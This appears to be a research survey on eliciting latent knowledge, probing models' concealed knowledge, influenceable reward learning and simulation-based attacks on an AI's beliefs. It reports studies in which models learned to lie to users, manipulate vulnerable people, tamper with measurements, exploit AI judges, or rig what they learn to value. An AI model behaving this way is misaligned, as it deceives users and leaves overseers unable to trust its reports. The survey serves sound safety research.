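In ARC's counterexample, a robber first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has represented the rigged camera, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that the diamond will be safe *or* that people will think so. An honest reporter would have to wait until it finds whether the diamond will be safe.

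These counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it usually would. ARC was fairly optimistic in 2021, and Christiano gave perhaps a 50 percent chance that some method works even in the worst case. ARC thought limiting computation was especially promising, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's conclusions, while a human simulator may have to do difficult reasoning of its own.

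Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of this argument into theorems. They define an honest answer as the one the AI itself considers most probable. If $Y$ is the fact in question, $o$ is what the AI observes and $P_A$ is the probability according to its own model, then the answer $y$ is honest when

$$P_A(Y = y \mid o) \ge P_A(Y = y' \mid o) \quad \text{for every alternative } y'.$$

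During training, the AI earns reward when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, every optimal agent imitates the evaluator instead of answering honestly. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest agent or an imitator. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in a training set but miss a subtle bug later. An AI trained on those labels could have learned to report which programs are correct, or which ones the engineer would accept.

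The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not estimate how often training would fail. It also covers only training methods that favor no agent over another that performs equally well. ARC's penalties are meant to make training favor some of these agents over others, so the theorem does not rule them out.

### When the AI has no matching concept

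Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. ARC considers translating between an AI's model and a person's to be the core difficulty. John Wentworth generalizes this problem in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things they infer from what they see and hear, such as trees, cars and the happiness of others. They want other people to actually be happy, not just look happy. But "happy" and "people" are concepts in a human model of the world, and an AI with a different model may have nothing that corresponds to them.

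Wentworth's clearest example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with just believing that they are. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't find anything in the world that the wish refers to, however much it learns about the person.

Other examples show why asking people for more judgments might not help. Suppose an AI shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A mass killing takes place in some of them, but people notice it only when the pictures include news reports of it. The AI could conclude that they prefer killings to stay out of the news. If it asked them to rank its actions instead, they would have to predict each action's consequences. Their behaviour also can't show how much they value the happiness of strangers whom their choices never affect.

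An AI that uses the human model of the world may predict badly, but the things people value may have no definition in the AI's own model.

The dilemma is less severe for some concepts than for others. Wentworth expects even an alien to recognise trees as a pattern, because examining one tree reveals something about the rest. His later theorem with Lorell, on variables that carry over between models, makes that idea more precise. A concept can also be translated when no single variable corresponds to it. In one of ARC's examples, the predictor has no variable for the diamond's location but has one for what occupies each point in space, so a reporter could find the diamond by checking every point. With the ghosts, however, there is nothing to translate, and somebody has to decide what the AI should do instead.

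### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, turned ARC's vault into a test for language models. They generated short programs that put a diamond in a virtual vault, where a "protector" and a "robber" acted on it. Three measurements recorded the greatest shine among the vault's contents, the greatest hardness, and whether a printed description included the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector alters the shine and description measurements, and the robber then removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, so all three measurements falsely indicate a diamond.

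The researchers trained a model to predict the measurements, then tried to make it detect whether the diamond was really there. They had 5,000 trusted programs without tampering and 20,000 untrusted ones. Ten percent of the untrusted programs produced three false positives each. The detection methods could use the measurements from both sets but not the truth about the untrusted programs.

The main metric was the *AUROC*, which here is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen real diamond higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. One of them trained a probe to recognise when the measurements disagreed, because disagreement suggested that tampering had partly failed.

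That method also did best on a set of stories in which an AI has to make a profit and may deceive the auditor. But it did far worse than a probe trained on the true answers, and some simple methods tended to rank the deceptions above the real successes. On the task closest to ordinary programming work, telling correct programs from faulty ones that passed their tests, the simple baselines beat the more elaborate methods. The probe for disagreement needs failed attempts at tampering to learn from, so it might be least useful against an AI that successfully tampers with every measurement.

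In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually still find the correct answer, especially in the model's middle layers. This was encouraging because it showed that a model can still represent the truth while giving a false answer.

### Reading what a model knows

A probe also learns from labels, so it can learn the wrong concept in the same way as Demski's classifier. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested this with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu trained the model, Gemma-2-9B, until it lied to rivals every time.

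In the conversations with allies, the true value always matches the answer the game requires. A probe trained only on these conversations scored an average AUROC of 0.006 for finding the truth in conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair of cases the wrong way round. The information was still there, because a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, labelled with the true value, scored 1.000. The first probe behaved as if it had learned to read the required answer, so its low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

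The same kind of training gave different results in other models. In two models that had learned to give rivals a fixed answer whatever the secret value was, probes trained only on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for finding the truth. In another test with one prompt, two probes were perfectly accurate on allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Perfect accuracy where the two concepts agree therefore gives very little reason to trust a probe where they disagree.

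The successful probe had an advantage because Jayabahu could label the model's lies correctly, which real supervisors may be unable to do. It also learned from about twice as many examples. Since the prompt stated the secret value, the probe may have been detecting a stored copy of the prompt instead of a conclusion the model had reached.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for supervisors who have no reliable labels for the task. Some methods learn from labels on a much easier task. Others use no labels and look for consistency, for example by searching a model's internal activity for a feature that takes opposite values for a claim and its denial. Truth has this property, but so do other things, such as whether a particular person would agree with the claim.

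In one test, the methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. When the researchers added a character who agreed with one solution at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually changed it by less than 5. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Almost all the methods followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their correctness, even though the prompt asked about correctness.

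They also tried to detect malicious computer commands after training on sets that were at least 99 percent safe. Only one method scored above 0.75, a probe trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 in a large Llama model but only 0.67 in a smaller one. Canavan and colleagues warn that supervisors who really lack the answers would not know which of these results they were getting, so a method could fail unnoticed.

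Without labels, a method can find only concepts that the model already treats as important. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the prompt asked only for the better poem and the preference for the sun was unrelated to how the model judged poems.

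A probe can fail just because the questions come from a different source. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that probes for true medical answers mostly kept working when the language changed between formal and informal. But they failed when moved from one collection of questions to another, even when both came from exams.

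Probes may also add less than they seem to. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that most of the knowledge models seemed to conceal was already in the probabilities they gave to possible answers. The models often set the threshold between "yes" and "no" in the wrong place, and researchers could correct this without looking inside them. Knowledge that this kind of correction couldn't recover added only 0.008 to 0.076 to the score. This is good news for supervising present models, but it doesn't show how much a more capable model could conceal.

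### Changing the feedback

Demski concludes that designers have to change the kind of feedback they give instead of adding more labels. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose recording most training text as claims that somebody made. "This is a bridge" would become "this person said that this is a bridge". The AI would treat "this is a bridge" as a separate hypothesis that might explain the claim, and users could ask how probable that hypothesis was.

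This keeps $B$ and $L$ apart in the training data, but the AI still has to learn what $B$ means. Bengio and colleagues assume it will tend to settle on facts about the world, because one fact can explain what many people say in many contexts. They acknowledge that this needs testing, and that an AI might hold beliefs it can't express in words. They set out requirements for sorting claims from facts but don't give a finished method.

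*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good each evaluator is, then asking it for the answer an ideal evaluator would accept. The model would have to extrapolate, because no training label comes from an ideal evaluator. It might learn to report what it knows or to imitate a slightly more careful person.

Demski himself suggests that people judge the AI's hypotheses directly, for instance by classifying invented cases. He compares this to approval-directed agents, which rely on people's judgments of individual actions. Suppose the AI describes an imaginary valley where a bridge stands and nobody has ever labelled anything. People would say that somebody had built a bridge, which rules out $L$. No real training example could rule out $L$, because every real example has a labeller.

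The same approach can exclude some versions of the human simulator. People can consider a case in which the diamond is in the robber's van but everyone viewing the vault believes it is safe, and say that the diamond is not safe. This teaches the AI not to judge safety by the viewers' beliefs. But the AI could still learn to value what people would conclude from its description of a case. Those conclusions match the truth only if the description includes everything relevant and people understand it.

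Demski admits that nobody knows how to produce such descriptions for everything an advanced AI might model. If the AI thinks in concepts that people lack, it has to translate its hypotheses before anyone can judge them, which is the task ARC wanted the reporter to learn. ARC hoped people who could inspect an AI's model might recognise the right translation, but had no procedure for this. Until there is one, invented cases are most useful for ruling out misunderstandings that people can already imagine. The AI also chooses what to put in each description, so it can influence the judgments that are supposed to correct it.

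## When an AI can influence the people its values refer to

An AI that learns what to value from people's judgments can also change those judgments. Suppose a user is about to name a goal for an AI. The user is equally likely to name an easy goal, worth 10 if the AI achieves it, or a hard one, worth 2. The AI can ask a neutral question, or it can press the user to name the easy goal, which always works. If the AI values achieving whichever goal the user names, it expects

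$$\text{asking: } 0.5\times 10 + 0.5\times 2 = 6, \qquad \text{pressing: } 10.$$

Now suppose the AI values achieving what the user really wishes, and this is a fixed fact that pressure cannot change. A user under pressure names the easy goal regardless, so the AI learns nothing and has to guess. Its best guess is the easy goal, which is right half the time:

$$\text{asking: } 0.5\times 10 + 0.5\times 2 = 6, \qquad \text{pressing: } 0.5\times 10 = 5.$$

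Both AIs have values defined by what causes their observations, and neither gains anything from a fake camera image. They differ in whether their own actions can change what their values refer to.

### Rigged and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. A *learning process* is a rule that gives each possible reward function a probability based on the agent's complete history. The process is *riggable* if the agent's actions can change the reward function it learns on average. Pressing the user rigs the process because it raises the probability of the easy goal from 0.5 to 1.

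A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on which environment, $\mu$, the agent is in, so that the agent's history merely provides evidence about this:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what the first parent they ask recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The rule of following the first parent's recommendation can have different properties, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

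| What the child believes | The learning process is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child does not know on what | Uninfluenceable | Either parent reveals the same fact |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | The chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks, but if the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career |
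| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks a career by picking a parent |

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program gets reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program makes the swap, because it then gets reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

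Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also prove a partial converse, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that leads to the same behaviour, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This counterpart may need strange reward functions. In the middle row of the table, for example, a child whose parents would both say "banker" would have to value one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The chess program's uninfluenceable counterpart would still lose on purpose, because its behaviour is the same. An uninfluenceable process stops an agent from choosing its target, but the designers still have to choose a sensible target.

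A riggable process can make an agent act against every reward function it is considering. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses one point under both reward functions. The child would do better under either reward function by asking the father. But the child scores $10 - 1 = 9$ as a banker if it asks the mother and 1 as a doctor if it asks the father, so it asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues show that an optimal agent with an unriggable process never acts this way, while any riggable process would lead to such behaviour after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions.

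In one experiment, agents learned to move around a small grid with money in one square, a stethoscope in another and a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. The agent avoided them and went straight to the money. Because it asked neither parent, its reward function remained an equal mix of the banker and doctor rewards, which gave it a score of 4.9. Under the doctor reward function, it earned −0.1 and could have earned 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

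### Treating the wish as a hidden fact

Everitt and colleagues analyse two ways to make learning uninfluenceable. The first is *direct learning*, in which the agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, $\Theta^R_*$. It treats this function as a hidden fact about the user, and whatever the user says or does as evidence about it. The best-known version is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016. In their model, a person and an AI share a reward function that only the person knows. This gives the AI a reason to learn what the person wants and the person a reason to teach it.

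If $D$ is the user's feedback, $z$ the state of the world and $a$ the AI's action, the AI updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\Theta^R_* \mid D, z, a) \;\propto\; P(D \mid \Theta^R_*, z, a)\; P(\Theta^R_*).$$

The first factor on the right is the *likelihood*, the probability that a user with those wishes would give that feedback in that situation. If the AI pressures the user, they say "easy" with probability 1 whichever goal they really want, so the AI learns nothing from the answer and its belief stays at 50 percent.

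Everitt and colleagues conclude that a direct learner's only possible motive to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, such an agent would visit the user as soon as possible if it knew the user's corrections were trustworthy. This conclusion depends on their three earlier assumptions, applied to the feedback instead of the reward function. A public product review, for example, is not private in their sense because it also affects what other customers buy.

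The weak point is the likelihood, which specifies how the user's wishes lead to behaviour. The agent never observes those wishes directly, so it cannot learn this link from experience, and the designers have to supply it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested assuming that people act roughly rationally, choosing each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \cdot \text{value}}$, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that this does not describe feedback the agent has tampered with. For example, if a person says "easy" to end an argument, the model would wrongly treat the answer as a slightly unreliable choice between goals.

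If the designers forget about pressure and their likelihood implies that people always name their real wish, an AI that presses a user will take the forced answer as proof of what the user wants. This mistake alone gives the AI no reason to press, because the same assumption makes it expect half of all users to name the hard goal even under pressure. But if the AI learns from experience that pressure always works, and still interprets the answers by the designers' rule, it again expects 10 from pressing. As with Hibbard's agents, the protection depends on the AI using the same model to predict its evidence and to interpret it.

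A wrong likelihood can also make the AI ignore a correction. A direct learner that treats a user's objection as uninformative will not change its behavior in response. That is useful when the user is mistaken, but the AI might be wrong about which objections to dismiss.

### Asking what the user would have said

The second remedy does not require designers to specify how wishes lead to behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues explain it with an envelope. If an agent must maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence which function that was. If the reward function is whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can write its own. The designers can prevent this by telling the agent to maximise the reward function that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if they had not turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own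 note inside, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

In general, the agent uses the reward function that the user would have given if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$. For each possible environment, this gives

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_{\text{safe}}, \mu)\,P(R \mid h).$$

If the harmless policy in the opening example is to ask a neutral question, pressing is again worth 5 and asking is worth 6. Everitt and colleagues find that the only motive such an agent can have to influence its actual reward function is to make that function a better guide to the one the user would have given. This result needs the same assumptions as their earlier one for agents that protect their reward function. It also requires that the agent can learn how users decide on reward functions, and that users decide in the same way in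 the real and the imagined case.

The comparison between the counterfactual agent and an ordinary one depends heavily on which harmless policy is chosen. In the grid with the two parents, Armstrong and colleagues chose the policy of walking straight to the mother, so her answer became the standard. When the parents' answers were independent, the counterfactual agent averaged 5.0 points. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer, and averaged 2.45 by the mother's standard. If the father had been the right person to ask, the counterfactual agent would have looked much worse.

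This agent may also ignore a correction that the harmless policy would never have prompted. For example, if a household robot floods the kitchen, its owner may tell it never to touch the dishwasher again. The robot may ignore that instruction because the owner would not have given it if the robot had followed the harmless policy of standing still.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Everitt and colleagues suggest combining an uninfluenceable process with an agent that plans as if its learning process will never change. Such an agent has no motive to resist if users later replace the process, so the designers don't have to get everything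 right the first time.

### When wanting to know more is intrusive

Both remedies leave the agent with a motive to learn what the user wants. In the opening example, knowing the user's wish is worth 6 and guessing is worth 5. If the user would rather not say, the AI can gain up to one point by finding out some other way, such as reading private messages. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. It will hold back only if it thinks the user probably doesn't want to be interrogated and gives that wish enough weight. Uninfluenceable learning does not rule out such methods, because it restricts only which conclusions the agent can aim for.

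An assistant may even mislead someone in order to learn about them. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, extend cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to cases where neither the person nor the AI can see everything. In their terms, an assistant *interferes* if it gives the person less information than another action with otherwise identical effects would have given. In one example, a user chooses between two computers for a job. Both have ordinary processors, but the assistant makes one look as if it has graphics processors. The user picks the one they think they prefer, which shows the assistant which kind to choose for them in future. The assistant shares the user's goals exactly, and the deception helps it achieve those goals.

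Emmons and colleagues prove that an AI doesn't need this kind of interference if it and the person can exchange unlimited messages without penalty. They expect interference to remain a problem in practice, because messages take time and people and AIs sometimes misunderstand each other.

They find two other reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere:

- **The assistant knows something the person does not.** A user is choosing from ten versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the user's other software. If it can't tell the user, it can help by hiding the incompatible ones. A user who knows that it does this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one.
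- **The person makes mistakes.** A user has to choose between two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show a full manual or a summary that says only which setting is better. With $\beta = 1$ in the formula for roughly rational choice, the user gets an average of about 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The manual leads to more mistakes when the right setting is worth only 1, because the user then sees little difference between the options.

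In a simulation, an assistant could hide some of five products from a person choosing among them. If the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four, in effect making the choice for the person. If the assistant had no private information, every product it hid made the result worse.

Hiding information is not always best for an assistant. In another example, an assistant installs software on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation fails half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, the user's best choice is not to run it, which gives 0. With a log, the user runs it only when the software works and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, which reveals its own failures. A system whose reward depends on the user's approval could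 instead have a motive to hide them.

### Models trained on people's approval

Developers do not build today's chatbots as direct learners, and often train them on the approval itself, so an answer that tricks a user into approving can be rewarded as much as a good one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with prior safety training, to get positive ratings from simulated users. It learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. For example, it told users that a failed trip booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also encouraged users who wanted approval for drug use or violence.

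Most people would not reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2 percent of users did. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while behaving properly with almost everyone else. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as the original model.

The attempted remedies worked poorly. Safety examples had little effect on the harmful therapy advice, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to notice.

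When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This is at least as consistent with a model that has learned to do whatever earned approval, and to produce reasons for doing it, as with one that is deliberately pursuing ratings. The study's users were also simulated, and in some settings their feedback was unrealistic.

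A milder version of the problem affected users in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's later explanation that a new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the main one. Neither account suggests that the model singled out vulnerable people.

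Training a model to win over an audience often makes it less honest, but the effect varies. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to appeal to simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content, such as false claims or populist rhetoric, increased in 18 of 20 comparisons with the original models. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, but the same training reduced disinformation in Llama's posts from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. One version of Qwen made more false claims in its sales pitches but won almost no extra customers. Real people preferred a trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, which suggests that what works on simulated customers also works on people to some extent.

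Making evaluators more critical may teach a model to lie more, unless they can also check what it tells them. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a game in which a model plays a prosecutor who must persuade a juror to convict. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,121 cases from London's Old Bailey court, a small Qwen model used more false information, misrepresentation and coercion. The increase was larger when the juror was harder to persuade.

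AI evaluators have similar weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge became steadily less accurate as the model in training learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Having models debate each other kept the judge's accuracy stable. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained against judges that did not reason before scoring learned to exploit those judges severely. Models trained against reasoning judges also did well when a stronger judge evaluated them. That is encouraging, but the stronger judge was another language model and may have shared some of the training judges' weaknesses.

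The largest test on people was Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which had 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India. When prompted to manipulate, a model could change participants' beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Developers who only count such tactics could therefore miss a model that uses few of them effectively. There is also evidence that models can learn to mislead real people without being asked to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who evaluate their answers to factual and programming questions. The stakes were lower than in the simulated therapy sessions, and the people were evaluators, not users seeking help.

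### When the wishes themselves change

The calculation in favour of asking assumed that pressure could not change the user's real wish. If it can, an AI that presses hard enough may make the user sincerely want the easy goal. An AI that values satisfying whatever the user wants at the time then expects 10 from pressing. Its beliefs are accurate, and the user is satisfied.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob does not want to see them, and the first is worth −100 by his current preferences. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth 100 to him. An AI that adds up his satisfaction at each step gets a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. If it plans at least three steps ahead, it will convert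 him.

Shortening the AI's planning horizon would protect Bob but not everyone. For example, clickbait gets more attention now but makes people trust the recommendations less later. An AI that plans only one step ahead will show clickbait, even when one that plans further ahead may not.

An AI could instead act on Bob's original preferences, which is roughly what a direct learner does if it assumes his wishes never change. This protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them, the AI will keep him believing them and pull him back if he begins to doubt them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of dealing with changing preferences and find a serious weakness in each.

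| How the AI judges a plan | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| By the person's preferences at each moment | It may change them into preferences that are easier to satisfy |
| By the person's final preferences | It can ignore every earlier objection |
| By the person's initial preferences | It may prevent the person from changing their mind |
| By the preferences the person would have had without the AI | It cannot aim to improve on them, and may still change the person in pursuing them |
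| By the preferences at each moment, with all influence on them forbidden | It may be unable to do anything |
| By the next step alone | It may use clickbait, and it cannot carry out longer plans |
| By one set of preferences that the designers consider correct | The designers have to make that choice for the person |
| By whether every version of the person would find it at least as good as inaction | It may be unable to do anything |

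The fourth rule resembles the counterfactual remedy, with inaction as the harmless policy. Carroll and colleagues show the rule's limits with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He will not pursue this on his own, but his AI could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate being one. An AI that follows his initial preferences, or those he would have had without the AI, will encourage him and leave him miserable. It changes his preferences as a side effect of giving him what he wanted, without having any motive to change them.

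Carroll and colleagues say an AI influences someone whenever it makes that person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. This is too broad to define manipulation, because it includes teaching and successful therapy. We also can't tell good influence from bad by the scores alone. A piano app that gets a reluctant beginner through the first month of practice could have the same scores as Bob's AI, −100 at first and 100 at every later step. Carroll and colleagues accept that the right answer may depend on facts their mathematical model leaves out.

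One such fact is how the AI brings about the change. Lying about a failed booking is manipulation even if the user ends up glad to have stayed at home. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls it "preference laundering" when a system gradually shapes the wishes it claims to serve. A system can do this through many small choices about what to show someone, without showing anything false, so a ban on lying would not be enough to prevent it.

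What the person thinks about the change also matters. Suppose Alice asks her AI to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If she has simply reconsidered, there is a good case for respecting her new decision. But if the AI has spent months soothing her worries about her health because this made her more satisfied, her new request is weak evidence that she would have approved of the change. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly represent a preference about how one's preferences change, and they suggest adding a way to do so. Even then, Alice's two instructions would conflict, and someone would have to decide how much authority the first should have over the second.

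## How simulated copies could mislead an AI about its environment

An AI that acts on its programmers' wishes can go wrong even if it never influences the programmers, because someone else may change what it believes about them. Attackers already try this by forging instructions. Probable environment hacking, described on Arbital, is a stranger attack that requires no contact with the AI.

### From keystrokes to simulators

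Suppose an AI receives keystrokes and values whatever the people who typed them really want. It has to infer who they are, so it considers every explanation of the keystrokes it can think of. Yudkowsky's argument then has five steps:

1. Somewhere far away, a superintelligence would like to influence our part of the universe, which our AI may one day control.
2. The superintelligence works out what kinds of AI young civilisations build, and simulates a great many of them. Our AI cannot tell their experiences from its own.
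3. Our AI can't observe any of this, but it can work out that a superintelligence would have reason to do it. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation.
4. Inside a simulation, the simulator decides what lies behind the keystrokes. It might create "programmers" who want as many paperclips as possible.
5. Our AI now believes that whoever typed its keystrokes probably wants paperclips, so it makes paperclips.

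The keystrokes are the same throughout. Only the AI's explanation of them changes, and its own reasoning about the superintelligence does all the damage.

Yudkowsky uses *logical decision theory* to explain why a superintelligence would run simulations that can't cause anything to happen here. In this family of theories, an agent treats its choice as fixing the result of a calculation wherever anyone performs or predicts that calculation. If our AI predicts the superintelligence accurately, then the superintelligence's decision to run the simulations also settles what our AI will predict, so it can choose as if it controlled our AI's beliefs. The simulations would use few resources compared with everything our AI might go on to control. The superintelligence would do even better if our AI expected simulations that the superintelligence never ran, but an AI that predicts it well would not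 make that mistake.

Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default if three conditions hold:

- The AI reasons about itself as part of the physical world, so it can ask which of several similar AIs it is.
- It thinks that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theory and care about what happens here.
- Its values tell it to do different things depending on what it believes about its environment.

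Cause-anchored values meet the third condition almost by definition. The other two depend on how the AI reasons and what it knows about, so designers could try to prevent either.

In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) described a related danger in defining a person mathematically as the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour. Someone with far more computing power could simulate the person and control the results. Yudkowsky wanted to name the attack after Christiano, who declined because he thought several others had seen the problem earlier. Yudkowsky traces the idea of manipulating an AI's beliefs with simulations to Rolf Nelson, who wanted to use it against a dangerous AI.

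### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The third step assumes that an AI which knows it has copies should doubt which one it is. Philosophers call a belief about who, where or when one is a *self-locating belief*. *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (Elga, 2004) discusses Dr. Evil, a villain who is about to destroy the Earth from a secure base on the moon. An organisation that never lies sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him, put the duplicate in a replica of the base, and given the duplicate exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. The organisation will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes.

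Dr. Evil and his duplicate both remember growing up as Dr. Evil. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should assign a probability of one half to being the duplicate, and should surrender. The general principle is that someone who knows that several people in the world are in indistinguishable states should consider themselves equally likely to be any of those people.

Elga's principle applies only within a single possible world, so you don't have to assign equal probability to being an ordinary person and being a brain in a vat in some other possible world. But if a maintenance man dusting a row of vats learns that all the brains in them are having the experience of dusting vats, he has reason to wonder whether he is one of those brains.

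Elga argues for equal probabilities with a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. Researchers duplicate a man called Al overnight, however the coin lands. When Al wakes up, he should still give heads 10 percent. If he then learned that he was Al and not the duplicate, this would tell him nothing about the coin, so

$$\frac{P(\text{heads, Al})}{P(\text{heads, Al}) + P(\text{tails, Al})} = 0.1.$$

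The controversial step is a similar claim about a different piece of information. Suppose Al learned that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga says that heads should still have a probability of 10 percent:

$$\frac{P(\text{heads, Al})}{P(\text{heads, Al}) + P(\text{tails, duplicate})} = 0.1.$$

Together the equations imply that $P(\text{tails, Al}) = P(\text{tails, duplicate})$. The same holds for heads, so Al should think he is equally likely to be the original or the duplicate. Elga supports the second equation with a version in which the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Someone wakes up either way, so waking up is no evidence about the coin.

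In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson objects that principles like Elga's usually confuse uncertainty with risk. Having no idea which of two people you are is different from knowing that you have a 50 percent chance of being each. If Weatherson is right, Dr. Evil may be unsure who he is without assigning any particular probability to being the duplicate, in which case he can't do the calculation that would lead him to surrender.

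Elga was also uneasy about the conclusion. Dr. Evil could protect himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains that share his experiences and will suffer if they surrender. His enemies could respond by making thousands of brains that will suffer if they don't, and he could then increase his to millions. Rival superintelligences might compete to influence an AI's beliefs in the same way.

### Counting copies and weighing explanations

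Suppose our AI is certain that a superintelligence has simulated it 999 times. If it gives all 1,000 copies equal weight, the probability that its programmers are the real ones is

$$\frac{1}{1000} = 0.1\%.$$

But the AI would not be certain that the simulations exist. Suppose it gives them a 10 percent chance. Elga's principle says how to divide probability among the copies in one world, but not whether a world should become more probable because it contains more copies. There are two obvious ways to continue:

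- The AI keeps the probability of the simulators' world at 10 percent and divides that among the copies. The probability that it is the real AI is then $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.001 = 90.01\%$.
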